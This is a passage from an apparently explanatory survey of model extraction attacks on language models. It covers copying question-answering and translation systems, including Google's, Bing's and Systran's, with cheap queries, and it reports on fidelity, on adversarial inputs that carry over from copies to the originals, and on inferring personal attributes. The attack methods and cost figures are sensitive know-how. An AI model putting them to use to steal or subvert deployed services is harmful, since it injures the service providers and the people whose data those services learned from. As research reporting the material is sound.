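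The clues a model uses can also be invisible to people. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) removed words from questions given to a SQuAD model (again from before BERT) for as long as its answer stayed the same. The shortened questions averaged 2.3 words. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model still answered correctly, with more confidence than before. People who saw the shortened questions scored 31.7 F1, compared with 80.6 for people who saw the full ones.

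### Do the victim's answers to nonsense mean anything?

If a question has no right answer, the victim's choice might be largely an accident of its training. To find out, Krishna and colleagues trained five victims on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed. All five scored between 90 and 90.5 F1 on real questions. They then compared the five models' answers in pairs, again using F1:

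| Questions | Average agreement between victims |
|---|---|
| SQuAD training questions | 96.9 |
| SQuAD test questions | 90.4 |
| Nonsense questions about Wikipedia passages | 53.0 |
| Nonsense questions about random words | 41.2 |

So about half of the victim models' answers to meaningless questions depended on the random seed, which has nothing to do with the task. Models trained separately on the same task agreed on the other half, and the copies presumably learned to answer real questions from these shared answers.

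BERT can learn to answer SQuAD questions even when half the answers in its training set are arbitrary. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, replaced some of the correct training answers with random pieces of the same passage and fine-tuned BERT-base on the result. On the answerable questions of SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the dataset, the model scored 78.5 F1 with no wrong answers in training, 77.1 with 10% wrong, 73.9 with 50% and 32.1 with 90%. The random answers largely cancel out because they pull the model in many different directions, while the correct ones all pull it in the same direction.

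This tolerance comes partly from SQuAD itself. When Sen and Saffari made half the answers wrong in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with much longer passages, the score fell from 46.8 to 10.9. In QuAC, where the questions come from conversations, it fell from 20.3 to 1.8. An attacker who sent nonsense to a model trained on one of those datasets might learn very little from the answers. Krishna and colleagues tested extractive question answering only on SQuAD, so their success may not carry over to harder reading tasks.

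If copies learn from what the victims' answers have in common, queries on which the victims agree should make better training data. Krishna and colleagues tested this by sorting their largest sets of queries by how much the five victims agreed. Copies trained on the queries with the most agreement consistently beat copies trained on the same number of random queries, and copies trained on the queries with the least agreement did worst. The difference was largest when the training sets were small.

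In a blog post about this research, *How to steal modern NLP systems with gibberish?*, Krishna and Papernot (2020) suggest that agreement shows how close a query is to the real data. They also explain that an attacker could not use this method as it stands, because it requires several versions of the victim and an API normally offers only one. The attacker would also have to pay for a large pool of answers and then discard most of them. Krishna and colleagues propose measuring agreement between several copies instead, which an attacker could run locally, but they did not test this.

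### What people made of the questions

Krishna and colleagues tested whether the queries on which all five victim models agreed just happened to make sense. They recruited fifteen graduate students who did not know the purpose of the study, and three of them answered each set of twenty questions.

On real SQuAD questions, the students gave exactly the reference answer 77% of the time. On nonsense questions that all five victims had answered identically, the students matched the victims' answer 23% of the time when the passage was real and 22% when it was random. Their F1 scores were 33 and 32 respectively, very close to those of Feng and colleagues' participants on shortened questions.

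A match of 22% is low for a question with an agreed answer, but it is far above chance, because a passage contains thousands of possible answers. In interviews, the students said they had looked for names and other entities near words from the question, which is roughly the rule that Weissenborn and colleagues describe. They also agreed with one another more often on queries where the victims had agreed. With real passages, two students gave identical answers 35% of the time on the queries with the highest agreement among the victims and 20% on those with the lowest. With random passages, the figures were 20% and 5%.

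Each set had only twenty questions, so none of these percentages is precise, but the students seem to have found part of the pattern that the victims followed. Krishna and colleagues could not explain the rest, and called most of the nonsense questions and their answers "mysterious to humans".

### When the model can decline to answer

Every question in SQuAD 1.1 has an answer in its passage, so a model trained on it always returns an answer. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, saw this as a weakness of the dataset, because a model only has to find the words that look most related to the question. Their SQuAD 2.0 adds 53,775 questions that the passage does not answer. Crowdworkers wrote these to look like ordinary questions. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales. The passage mentions the treaty without naming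 it, and the same sentence contains a plausible wrong answer, the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

A model trained on SQuAD 2.0 can return "no answer", and Krishna and colleagues' victim did so for most of their nonsense: 78.6% of the queries with Wikipedia passages and 97.2% of those with random words. The copies suffered badly. These are their F1 scores on real questions:

| Model | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions | All |
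|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 82.1 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| Copy from Wikipedia passages | 67.6 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
| Copy from random words | 26.6 | 70.9 | 48.8 |

About half of the test questions are unanswerable, so a model that declines to answer every question scores 50. The copy trained on random words scored slightly below this baseline. The copy trained on Wikipedia passages beat it by 14 points, while the victim model beat it by 30.

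Nizar and Kobren's copy, made with BERT-base and Wikipedia passages, scored only 57.9. BERT-base did almost as well on SQuAD 2.0, scoring 53.5, when Sen and Saffari fine-tuned it on a different dataset, made up of real questions from Google searches.

Both teams attribute this to the lack of answers. If an attacker sent 130,319 queries, the size of SQuAD 2.0's training set, the rates above imply that about 28,000 would get an answer if the passages came from Wikipedia, but only about 3,600 if they were random words. The copy would learn little from the other queries except to decline to answer.

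A shortage of answers probably does not explain everything, because the copy trained on Wikipedia passages was also poor at recognising unanswerable questions. It scored 61.1 on them, although nearly four fifths of its training examples were labelled "no answer", probably because these examples were of the wrong kind. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang found that unanswerable questions are much easier to spot when a program makes them than when people write them. Their best model scored 89.6 F1 when a program had made them by swapping names, numbers and other words, but 67.6 on SQuAD 2.0, where people wrote them. Gibberish should be even easier to spot, so a copy can learn to reject it without learning to notice when a passage does not answer a well-formed question.

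Krishna and colleagues point out that an attacker can easily get around the first problem by removing some or all of the unanswered queries before training. This requires a larger budget. At the rate they estimated for SQuAD 1.1, collecting 87,599 answered queries would take about 410,000 queries and $540 with Wikipedia passages, or 3.1 million queries and $4,100 with random words. Nizar and Kobren also expected a larger budget to help, but kept to the original one so that they could compare the two datasets fairly. Neither team tried this filtering, so it is unclear how much of the lost performance it would recover.

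Filtering does not help with the second problem. To copy when the victim model declines to answer, the attacker would need to write or find realistic questions that the passage does not answer. An attacker with a supply of sensible questions would have little need for meaningless ones, and the victim would answer the sensible ones at its normal rate.

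## How were commercial translation systems copied?

In 2020 Wallace and colleagues copied the translation systems of Google, Bing and Systran, a translation software company. Each copy scored within 0.6 BLEU of the original when translating English news into German. The services returned no probabilities, so the attack used a training method that needs only the translations.

### Learning from whole sentences

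The training method is older than the attack. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, developed it to make translation models small enough to run on a phone. A neural translation model writes one word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, given the source sentence and the words it has already written. The probability of a complete translation t of a source sentence s is the product of these:

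p(t | s) = p(t₁ | s) × p(t₂ | s, t₁) × p(t₃ | s, t₁, t₂) × …

The obvious way to distil a large model (the teacher) into a small one (the student) is to train the student to match the teacher's probabilities at every step, which requires access to those probabilities.

Kim and Rush instead match the probabilities of complete translations. In principle, the student should minimise −Σ q(t | s) log p(t | s), where q and p are the teacher's and student's probabilities of translation t given source sentence s, and the sum runs over every possible t. There are far too many translations to sum over, so Kim and Rush replace the teacher's distribution with its best translation, ŷ, which reduces the sum to −log p(ŷ | s). This is the standard way to train a translation model, except that the teacher's translation replaces a human one. Kim and Rush find ŷ with beam search, which keeps several promising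 unfinished translations at each step.

Between English and German, training a student model on the teacher's whole translated sentences worked better than training it to match the teacher's probabilities word by word, even though the teacher's best translation accounted for only 1.3% of its probability on average. A student with 84 million parameters scored 17.6 BLEU when it learned from human translations, 17.7 when it also learned from the teacher's word probabilities, and 19.0 when it learned from the teacher's whole sentences. The teacher, which had 221 million parameters, scored 19.5. From Thai to English, the two methods were about equally good, with scores of 13.6 for word probabilities and 13.4 for whole sentences.

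Kim and Rush suspect that the student benefits from using its limited capacity on the translations the teacher rates as most probable, instead of on all the possible ones. Consistent with this, the student's top translation accounted for 16.9% of its probability after training on the teacher's translations, compared with 0.9% for a student trained on human translations.

De Gibert, Attieh and colleagues (2026) point out in *KD4MT* that the method also works without human translations, because the student needs only text in the source language, which the teacher translates. In almost half of the 105 papers they reviewed on distillation for translation, the teacher and student were the same size, so the technique is not used only to shrink models.

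### A trial run on known victims

Before turning to commercial services, Wallace and colleagues attacked models they had trained themselves, which let them vary how much the attacker knew. The task was to translate German TED talks into English. They used two architectures, the Transformer and a convolutional network. The Transformer, the design behind BERT and most later language models, can use information from every other word in the sentence when it processes a word. The convolutional network combines neighbouring words layer by layer.

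In the easiest condition, the attacker had the same architecture as the victim and the German sentences from its training set, though not their human translations. In the other conditions, the attacker had a different architecture, different sentences or both. The different sentences came from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament debates, and the attacker used three times as much text. All scores are BLEU. The news test measures how well the models translate text unlike the talks.

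| Victim (talks / news) | Copy | Queries | Talks | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (34.6 / 19.8) | Transformer | Victim's training sentences | 34.4 | 19.9 |
| Transformer (34.6 / 19.8) | Convolutional | Victim's training sentences | 34.2 | 19.2 |
| Transformer (34.6 / 19.8) | Transformer | Parliamentary debates, 3× | 33.9 | 19.3 |
| Transformer (34.6 / 19.8) | Convolutional | Parliamentary debates, 3× | 33.8 | 18.9 |
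| Convolutional (34.3 / 19.2) | Transformer | Victim's training sentences | 34.2 | 19.3 |

An attacker who knew neither the victim's architecture nor its training text built a copy that scored 0.8 points below the victim. Using a different architecture lowered the score very little, which agrees with earlier research on distillation. Wallace and colleagues were less sure what to expect from the parliamentary debates, because a model trained on talks might translate them very badly.

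The copy could still learn from parliamentary debates, but more slowly. Debates contain fewer of the words and phrases that speakers use in talks, and the victim's translations of them were probably worse, so the copy learned less from each query that was useful for the test. But German grammar and the most common words are the same in both, so the copy could make up much of the difference with more text. It lost half a point even though the attacker had three times as much text, and would presumably have lost more with equal amounts.

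All the queries in this experiment were well-formed sentences. Krishna and colleagues had just shown that gibberish queries were enough to copy a question answering model, but Wallace and colleagues did not try them on translation.

### Google, Bing and Systran

To copy each commercial system, Wallace and colleagues had it translate about 4.5 million English sentences into German, then trained a large Transformer on the translations. The English sentences came from WMT14, a public set of training data for translation research.

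They also copied Google's translation from Nepali into English, a language pair with much less training data. They queried it with about 100,000 sentences from the Nepali Wikipedia and two million from other websites. They left out Bing and Systran because these either did not offer Nepali or translated it poorly.

| System | Test | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, English–German | News | 32.0 | 31.5 |
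| Bing, English–German | News | 32.9 | 32.4 |
| Systran, English–German | News | 27.8 | 27.6 |
| Google, English–German | Talks | 32.0 | 31.1 |
| Bing, English–German | Talks | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Systran, English–German | Talks | 32.0 | 31.4 |
| Google, Nepali–English | FLoRes, a public test set | 22.1 | 22.0 |

The gap between the copies and the original systems was slightly larger on the talks, which were unlike the copies' training sentences, but it never exceeded 0.9 points.

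The three German copies had the same architecture and learned from the same English sentences, and differed only in which system had translated those sentences. On news, the copy of Bing scored almost five points higher than the copy of Systran. Each copy was about as good as the system it had learned from, so most of its quality must have come from the victim's translations rather than the attacker's choice of model or text.

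The best public system at the time scored 15.1 on the same Nepali test, seven points below Google's. An attacker could close that gap by copying Google's system, without any human translations.

The commercial systems had probably not seen WMT14's training set, since Wallace and colleagues found that they scored about equally well on its training and test sentences. If the systems had trained on WMT14, they would have translated the training sentences unusually well.

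Later accounts sometimes give much higher scores for these copies. The survey *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025) lists 65.6 for Google, 67.7 for Bing and 69.0 for Systran. These are inter-system BLEU scores, which measure agreement with the victim system. No system in the experiment scored close to 65 against human translations.

### What the queries cost

Wallace and colleagues estimated the price of the German data in three ways. The English sentences contained 640,654,771 characters, and the services charged by the character:

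- **Google's API** was free for the first 500,000 characters and cost $20 per million after that. The remaining 640.15 million characters would have cost $12,803.
- **Bing's API** offered a $6,000 plan with a billion characters a month. The sentences would have used less than two thirds of it.
- **The free demo pages** on the services' websites would have cost the attacker only computer time. At five seconds per sentence, 4,468,840 sentences take about 6,207 hours. At the cheapest cloud rate, $0.0016 an hour, that comes to about $10.

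They give no figure for Systran's API because they could not find its prices.

The $10 figure depends on the service allowing millions of free queries. A single machine would also need more than eight months, so a faster attack would require many machines running at once. The two API prices better reflect what a company would have paid in 2020 to get the data openly.

All three estimates cover only the cost of the data, leaving out training, staff time and failed attempts. Wallace and colleagues trained their models on specialised processors that Google provided through a research programme, and an attacker would have to rent something similar.

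### Why a copy can learn faster than its victim

In the trial on TED talks, Wallace and colleagues noticed that the copy learned faster than the victim had. Both were the same kind of model and were trained on the same German sentences, but the copy learned from the victim's translations instead of human ones. The copy's final score was no higher, at 34.4 BLEU compared with the victim's 34.6.

The researchers think this is probably because machine translations are simpler than human ones. Three human translators might turn "Vielen Dank" into "Thank you very much", "Many thanks" and "Thanks a lot", and a model trained on their work has to account for all three. A translation model tends to use just one, which a copy can learn quickly.

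Zhou, Gu and Neubig (2019) measured the complexity of a translation dataset in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation*. For each source word x, they estimated the probability p(y | x) that its translation is the word y, and calculated the entropy of these probabilities. The entropy is zero if x always has the same translation and rises as the translations become more varied. The dataset's complexity is the average entropy over all source words.

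One experiment used English sentences from Europarl that had human translations into German, French and Spanish, and mixed the three languages in one training set. The English input doesn't indicate which language a model trained on this mixture should produce.

| Training data | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Human translations, all three languages | 3.67 |
| Human translations, one language picked at random for each sentence | 3.30 |
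| Human translations, German only | 3.12 |
| Human translations, French only | 2.89 |
| Human translations, Spanish only | 2.81 |
| A model's translations, after training on all three languages | 2.64 |

The model's translations were still in a mixture of languages, but they varied less than human translations into Spanish alone. The model generally produced each sentence in one language, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that its choice of language was more systematic than chance.

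They also measure how far the machine translations depart from the human ones, because a dataset can be simple and still useless, as it would be if every sentence had the same translation. Their experiments used models that produce all the words of a sentence at once, which have particular trouble when several translations are possible. The copies that Wallace and colleagues trained produced one word at a time and should have less trouble with this, so the explanation is plausible for them but not proven.

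More recent work supports the idea that a model's translations can be better training material than human ones. In *Introducing the NewsPaLM MBR and QE Dataset*, Finkelstein, Vilar and Freitag (2024) trained a translation model from scratch on the output of a large language model. It did better than a model trained on a standard set of web translations 300 times larger, and better than one trained on the best part of that set. But the web contains many poor translations, and Finkelstein and colleagues used automatic quality measures to choose among several candidate translations of each text. Their data was probably better as well as simpler, and the experiment does not show how much each difference helped.

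### Copies that beat the original

The copies of Google, Bing and Systran were slightly worse than the originals. Xu, He and colleagues (*Student Surpasses Teacher*, 2021) made copies that were better than the originals by limiting each to one kind of text. They had Google and Bing translate into English two million German sentences from European legal documents and 579,000 from German translations of the Koran. They trained a separate copy for each kind of text and tested it on 1,000 sentences of the same kind.

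| Text | Service copied | Service's BLEU | Copy's BLEU | Query cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Google | 30.43 | 31.99 | $6,822 |
| Law | Bing | 34.22 | 35.45 | $3,396 |
| Law | Both | – | 34.94 | $10,218 |
| Koran | Google | 14.31 | 14.63 | $1,211 |
| Koran | Bing | 13.24 | 13.71 | $590 |
| Koran | Both | – | 15.25 | $1,801 |

Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to specialisation. A commercial service has to handle all kinds of text, while the copy adapts to just one kind, either legal German or the Koran. If the service usually translates a legal term correctly, a copy trained on thousands of examples of the term will probably learn the usual translation and so avoid some of the service's mistakes.

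Part of the gain may come from pretraining, because these copies started from mBART, a model already trained on text in many languages. Xu and colleagues also attacked two victims that they had trained themselves, using copies with no pretraining. On legal text, these copies still beat their victims, by 0.5 and 1.2 points. On the Koran, one was 0.2 points better and the other was very slightly worse. Specialisation therefore seems to help even without pretraining, but not in every domain.

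Learning from two services at once had mixed results. It gave the best copy on the Koran, but on law the combined copy was worse than the copy of Bing alone, probably because Google's translations were almost four points worse than Bing's.

Human translators would have charged much more. Xu and colleagues estimated the price, at 80 cents a sentence, as $1.6 million for the legal text and $463,000 for the Koran. But human translations would have produced much better models. In the experiment with their own victim models, the best copy scored 25.7 on legal text, while a model of the same design trained on human translations of the same documents scored 38.5. A model's answers may be easy to learn from, but they contain its errors, and a general model makes many on specialised text.

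### Translation by large language models

Many people now translate with general-purpose language models, and researchers use these models as teachers in the same way. De Gibert and colleagues describe this as an increasingly common source of training data, especially for languages with few human translations. They also cite a 2024 method that trains one student on the combined translations of several closed commercial systems. The papers call this distillation, but Wallace and colleagues presented the same procedure as an attack.

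The same group tried it on a large scale in *Scaling Low-Resource MT via Synthetic Data Generation with LLMs* (De Gibert, Attieh and colleagues, 2025). They had a language model translate English parliamentary debates into seven languages that have little training data. The model was GPT-4o, according to *TransClean* (2026). They then matched translations of the same English text to get data for 147 more language pairs. The translations contained errors but still substantially improved smaller translation systems.

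*From LLM to NMT* (Enis and Hopkins, 2024) describes a smaller case with Yoruba, which has over 44 million native speakers but few translations to train on. Enis and Hopkins paid $46.06 to have Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, translate 7,996 sentences from Yoruba news articles into English. They also ran the same sentences through Google Translate. They then took a model with 1.3 billion parameters that could already translate Yoruba and trained one version on each set of translations, mixed with other data.

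The table shows scores from a version of BLEU that splits words into smaller pieces and from chrF++, which also counts matching runs of letters.

| System | BLEU | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, translating whole articles | 26.17 | 47.06 |
| Google Translate | 21.09 | 41.99 |
| Small model before this training | 22.82 | 43.23 |
| Small model trained on Claude's answers | 22.61 | 44.15 |
| Small model trained on Google's answers | 20.81 | 42.29 |

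Claude's answers raised one score by 0.9 points and lowered the other by 0.2, so the benefit was small at best. The small model remained about three points behind Claude on both measures. The test had only about 100 sentences, so such small differences are unreliable. Google's answers had a clearer effect, making the small model worse and bringing it close to Google's own scores, much as the copy of Systran had ended up close to the original.

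Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, set out explicitly to copy a language model's translation ability, and used just 16 queries for each language. The victim was GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, and the copy was Llama 3, an open model with eight billion parameters. These are the BLEU scores, converted to the 100-point scale, for translation into English:

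| From | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 before | Llama 3 after 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 37.7 | 13.0 | 30.2 |
| Czech | 31.3 | 10.5 | 24.5 |
| Finnish | 25.2 | 8.5 | 17.3 |

Their own training method raised the scores in the final column by between 0.4 and 2.3 points. Sixteen sentences are too few to teach a model German, so Llama must have already learned most of what it needed, and the examples mainly got it to use what it had learned.

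Liang and colleagues place translation among the tasks where the copy improves a lot but a gap remains that is hard to close, because they argue that translation requires knowledge the copy lacks. Their gap of about seven points is much larger than the half point that separated Google and Bing from their copies on news, but those copies had learned from 4.5 million answers. Liang and colleagues found that extra queries soon stopped helping on a test of everyday physical reasoning. They did not check whether the same was true of translation, where more queries might close much more of the gap.

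## How closely does the copy behave like the original?

Most of these copies did their tasks nearly as well as the originals, but that does not mean they gave the same answers.

### Accuracy, fidelity and equivalence

In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues distinguish accuracy and fidelity (agreement with the victim) from functional equivalence, a stricter goal that requires the copy to give the same answer as the victim on every possible input. Fidelity depends on the kind of input. For example, a copy might agree with its victim on nearly all film reviews but on very few strings of random words.

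Training a copy on the victim's answers almost never produces an equivalent model. Jagielski and colleagues showed this with a classifier of clothing pictures that was about 90% accurate. They trained the copy ten times on the same answers, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The resulting copies agreed on 93.4% of ordinary test pictures, 67.1% of adversarial inputs (pictures altered to cause mistakes) and 60.2% of random-pixel images. Even when they fixed the starting weights and data order, leaving only tiny variations in the processor's arithmetic, agreement was only 93.7%, 73.6% and 65.7%.

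Researchers have made near-perfect copies of very small networks by computing the weights directly. In a network with one hidden layer of simple on-off units, the output follows a straight line as the input changes, until a unit switches on or off. The change of slope at that point reveals the weights leading into that unit. They used about 600,000 queries to copy a network of 50,000 parameters, and the copy matched the original on all 10,000 test images. The method needs outputs with about 16 significant digits and fails on deeper networks, so it does not work on BERT-large, which has 24 layers. Attackers who want to copy a model of that size have to train an imitation.

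### Question answerers on fresh nonsense

Krishna and colleagues compared their copied question answerers with the victim on real SQuAD questions and on new nonsense questions made the same way as the copy's training questions. The last column below gives the agreement between victims that differed only in random seed. All figures are F1.

| Questions | Copy and victim | Two victims with different seeds |
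|---|---|---|
| Real questions, copy trained on Wikipedia passages | 86.6 | 90.4 |
| Real questions, copy trained on random words | 78.1 | 90.4 |
| Fresh nonsense about Wikipedia passages | 59.2 | 53.0 |
| Fresh nonsense about random words | 50.5 | 41.2 |

The copies did worst on the kind of question they had trained on, probably because many of the victim's answers to nonsense are accidents of its training and follow no simple rule that a copy could learn. A copy could still memorise these answers. On a sample of about 88 queries from its own training set, the copy trained on Wikipedia passages gave the victim's exact answer 94.3% of the time.

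The copies learned something specific to the victim, since they agreed with it on nonsense inputs six to nine points more than a second model trained on the same real data as the victim did. On real questions, the second model agreed with the victim more than the copies made with nonsense queries did. Someone who had SQuAD's training set could therefore have built a closer match on ordinary questions without querying the victim at all.

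### How many mistakes the classifiers shared

For a classifier with two labels, the published scores are enough to calculate how many mistakes the copy and the victim share. On SST-2, the victim was wrong on 6.9% of sentences, the copy trained on Wikipedia text was wrong on 8.6%, and the two disagreed on 5.1%. Because each sentence has only one wrong label, they disagreed only when exactly one of them was wrong. If s is the percentage on which both were wrong, then (6.9 − s) + (8.6 − s) = 5.1, so s = 5.2. The copy therefore repeated about three quarters of the victim's mistakes. The same calculation for the larger BoolQ attack also gives three quarters.

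If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the SST-2 copy would have repeated only about 9% of the original's. But there are ambiguous sentences that almost any classifier gets wrong, so an independently trained model would also share many of the original's mistakes. Krishna and colleagues did not measure how many, so it is unclear how much of the overlap came from copying.

### Translations that match

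For comparison, Wallace and colleagues trained two translation Transformers on the same human translations of TED talks, using different random seeds. They measured the inter-system BLEU between the two, as they did between each copy and its victim.

| Pair of systems | Inter-system BLEU |
|---|---|
| Two Transformers with different seeds | 62.1 |
| Transformer and Transformer copy, victim's training sentences | 69.7 |
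| Transformer and Transformer copy, parliamentary debates | 67.7 |
| Transformer and convolutional copy, victim's training sentences | 66.2 |
| Transformer and convolutional copy, parliamentary debates | 63.2 |
| Convolutional network and Transformer copy, victim's training sentences | 69.7 |

Every copy behaved more like its victim than the second Transformer behaved like the first. A copy is trained on its victim's translations and so can learn the victim's wording, while two models trained on human translations can end up with different wording. The advantage nearly disappeared when the attacker knew neither the architecture nor the training sentences, although that copy was also handicapped by its different design.

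The scores for the copies of commercial systems on English–German news (65.6 for Google, 67.7 for Bing and 69.0 for Systran) are harder to interpret, because nobody outside the companies can retrain their systems with a new seed for comparison, and any two good systems will produce some of the same wording. Still, a copy that translates better doesn't necessarily match its original more closely. The copy of Systran was the worst translator of the three, about four points behind the copy of Google, but it matched its original most closely.

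### Copies that are more accurate than the original

Xu and colleagues' specialised copies of Google's and Bing's translation services scored higher than the services themselves, and their copies of sentiment classifiers did so by a much larger margin. To make the sentiment copies, they sent short film reviews and sentences from financial documents to Google's and IBM's services, then fine-tuned BERT on the returned scores. The table shows accuracy against human labels, with the copies' results averaged over five runs.

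| Text | Service copied | Service | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Google | 84.6% | 88.3% |
| Film reviews | IBM | 87.3% | 89.2% |
| Film reviews | Both | – | 89.8% |
| Financial sentences | Google | 68.4% | 83.9% |
| Financial sentences | IBM | 58.7% | 85.0% |
| Financial sentences | Both | – | 89.8% |

The queries to Google for the film reviews cost $5, and the rest were free. The 26-point gain on the financial test set is far too large to be due to chance, even though the set had only 396 sentences.

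The explanation is probably the same as for legal terms in translation: the copy learns the service's usual answer and so avoids some of its occasional mistakes. BERT's pretraining may help too. Xu and colleagues call this domain adaptation, because the copy adapts to one kind of text using labels from a model built for another. They support it with a theoretical bound:

copy's error on the new text ≤ victim's error on its own text + 2 × distance between the two kinds of text + copy's disagreement with the victim

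The bound limits how bad the copy can be, but it does not explain why the copy is better. Applying the same reasoning to the victim gives only the first two terms, so the victim's guarantee is at least as good as the copy's. The evidence for the explanation comes from the experiments.

Using several victims helps because they make different mistakes. To test this, Xu and colleagues split a set of long film reviews into four parts and trained a classifier on each. These four victims were 84.5% to 86.6% accurate on short film reviews. A copy trained on all four victims' answers reached 89.2%, which beat both a victim trained on all the long reviews (87.9%) and a copy of that victim (88.6%).

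As with translation, a model trained on good human labels can still be much better than a copy. In a version of the experiment where the researchers trained the victim models themselves, the best copy scored 90.5% on financial sentences, while BERT trained on human labels scored 97.7%. On short film reviews, their scores were almost the same, at 91.6% and 91.5%.

The more accurate a copy is than the original, the more often the two must disagree. IBM's service classified 58.7% of the financial sentences correctly and its copy 85.0%, so they must have disagreed on at least 26% of them. A copy of two services has no single original to match. Higher accuracy is an excellent result for a competitor, but it would be a drawback for someone who wanted to use the copy to find sentences that IBM's classifier gets wrong.

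### Do attacks on the copy work on the original?

A more direct test of shared mistakes is to find adversarial inputs using the copy and then try them on the victim. If the two models had unrelated weaknesses, few of these inputs would also fool the victim.

Wallace and colleagues tried this on the three commercial translation systems. They define a loss that is low when the copy makes the desired mistake, then use the copy's parameters to compute the loss's gradient g with respect to the vector e that represents an input word. Replacing the word with another, whose vector is e′, changes the loss by roughly (e′ − e) · g. Their method uses this estimate to shortlist the 50 most promising replacements at each position, tests them on the copy, keeps the best one, and repeats.

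They ran two attacks on 200 English sentences. In the first, they changed a few words to make one word of the German translation flip to its opposite. In the second, they replaced as much of the sentence as possible with nonsense while keeping the copy's translation the same. An attacker could use this to get an offensive translation from an input that looks like gibberish. The attacks succeeded on the copies for 77% to 91% of the sentences. The table shows how many of the successful attacks also worked on the real system.

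| System | Flipped word | Nonsense with unchanged translation |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 22.0% | 17.5% |
| Bing | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Systran | 23.0% | 11.0% |

Most of the weaknesses were therefore specific to the copy. To see whether the copy was needed, Wallace and colleagues trained the same kind of model on human translations of the same sentences and attacked that model. The adversarial inputs they found worked on Google's system 8.8% of the time, which they describe as about half the copy's rate. Translation models share some mistakes even without copying, and copying roughly doubled the rate at which attacks carried over.

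The difference was larger in their controlled study, where 38% of the nonsense inputs transferred from the copy to the victim, compared with 11.5% between two Transformers trained on different halves of the data. When the victim returned deliberately altered translations, its agreement with the copy fell from 69.7 to 53.5 BLEU, and the transfer rate fell to 27%. That is still more than twice the rate between the two independent models, so the copy had kept weaknesses of the victim that a comparison of ordinary translations would miss.

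A few attacks developed on the copies also worked very well on the original systems. Wallace and colleagues used the copies to search for short phrases that would disrupt the translation of any sentence. Adding one such phrase to the end of the input changed Systran's translations so much that they scored 5.5 BLEU against its translations of the unaltered input, compared with around 60 when random word pieces were added. Another phrase made Bing leave out the phrase and everything after it in 76 of 100 test sentences. The researchers tried each type of phrase on only one system. They told all three companies about the problems.

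He and colleagues used misspellings to attack their copied classifiers. They again used the copy's gradients to find the words that mattered most to its prediction, then added typing errors to those words, such as missing or swapped letters. When the copy was made with as many queries as the victim had training examples, 36% to 65% of the altered texts fooled the victim, depending on the dataset. With five times as many queries, 43% to 77% did, and the rate rose on every dataset except the Trustpilot reviews, where the copy had hardly improved.

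Unlike Wallace and colleagues, they had no control model trained without the victim's answers. Some misspellings would confuse any classifier, so these rates overstate what copying contributed. Their tests with different architectures are more informative. These are the results on news topics:

| Victim | Copy | Copy's accuracy | Altered texts that fooled the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 91.0% | 59.3% |
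| BERT-large | BERT-base | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 90.7% | 37.2% |
| RoBERTa-base | BERT-base | 89.5% | 36.4% |
| XLNet-base | BERT-base | 89.3% | 34.4% |
| XLNet-large | BERT-base | 89.7% | 32.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | BERT-base | 89.7% | 27.7% |

All the copies were about equally accurate, but the share of attacks that also worked on the victim varied by a factor of two. RoBERTa and XLNet, another later pretrained model, may be harder to fool than BERT, but that cannot explain the difference between the two rows with BERT-base as the victim. In those rows, the larger copy was slightly more accurate, but its adversarial texts worked ten percentage points less often than those from a copy the same size as the victim.

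Nizar and Kobren found an even wider gap in question answering. They added a string of distracting words to the end of a SQuAD passage and kept swapping words until the copy's answer had nothing in common with the correct one. This cut the copy's F1 score from 83.6 to 9.7, but the same passages cut the victim's score only from 89.9 to 68.3. When they ran the search on the victim itself, using the probabilities that an API would normally hide, its score fell to 5.9.

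The researchers suspected that the search was exploiting quirks of the copy. In a stricter version, the search continued until all of the copy's most probable answers were wrong, not just the top one. The copy's score stayed about the same, at 10.9, but the victim's fell to 42.4. Passages that fool the copy more thoroughly are apparently more likely to exploit a weakness that both models share.

| Model attacked | Victim's F1, first version | Victim's F1, stricter version |
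|---|---|---|
| Copy trained on Wikipedia passages | 68.3 | 42.4 |
| Copy trained on random words | 76.1 | 52.2 |

The less faithful copy was also less useful for the attack. An older method that needs no copy cut the victim's score to 53.2 by adding a false statement that resembled the question, so it was more effective than the basic attack through a copy. The two approaches exposed partly different weaknesses. The victim's score was 31.9 when an attack on a passage counted as successful if either the stricter search or the false statement worked.

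### Guessing personal details from a copy

A faithful copy might also expose information about the people whose texts the victim learned from. Two versions of one study tested this, *Killing One Bird with Two Stones* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2021) and *Extracted BERT Model Leaks More Information than You Think!* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2022). The researchers fed texts with known attributes into a copied classifier and trained a small network to predict the attributes from the copy's internal vectors. They then used that network to predict the attributes of the victim's own training texts. The attributes were the author's age group and gender for blog posts and Trustpilot reviews, and which of five people a news item mentioned.

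The attacker must already have the training texts, so the method recovers a missing detail about a text rather than the text itself. The table converts the published figures into success rates, which are F1 scores for the news items and accuracies for the other two.

| Method | News: people | Blogs: age and gender | Trustpilot: age and gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the most common value | 50.1 | 50.4 | 61.9 |
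| Vectors from BERT before fine-tuning | 30.6 | 56.0 | 50.6 |
| Vectors from the copy | 84.2 | 65.7 | 64.0 |

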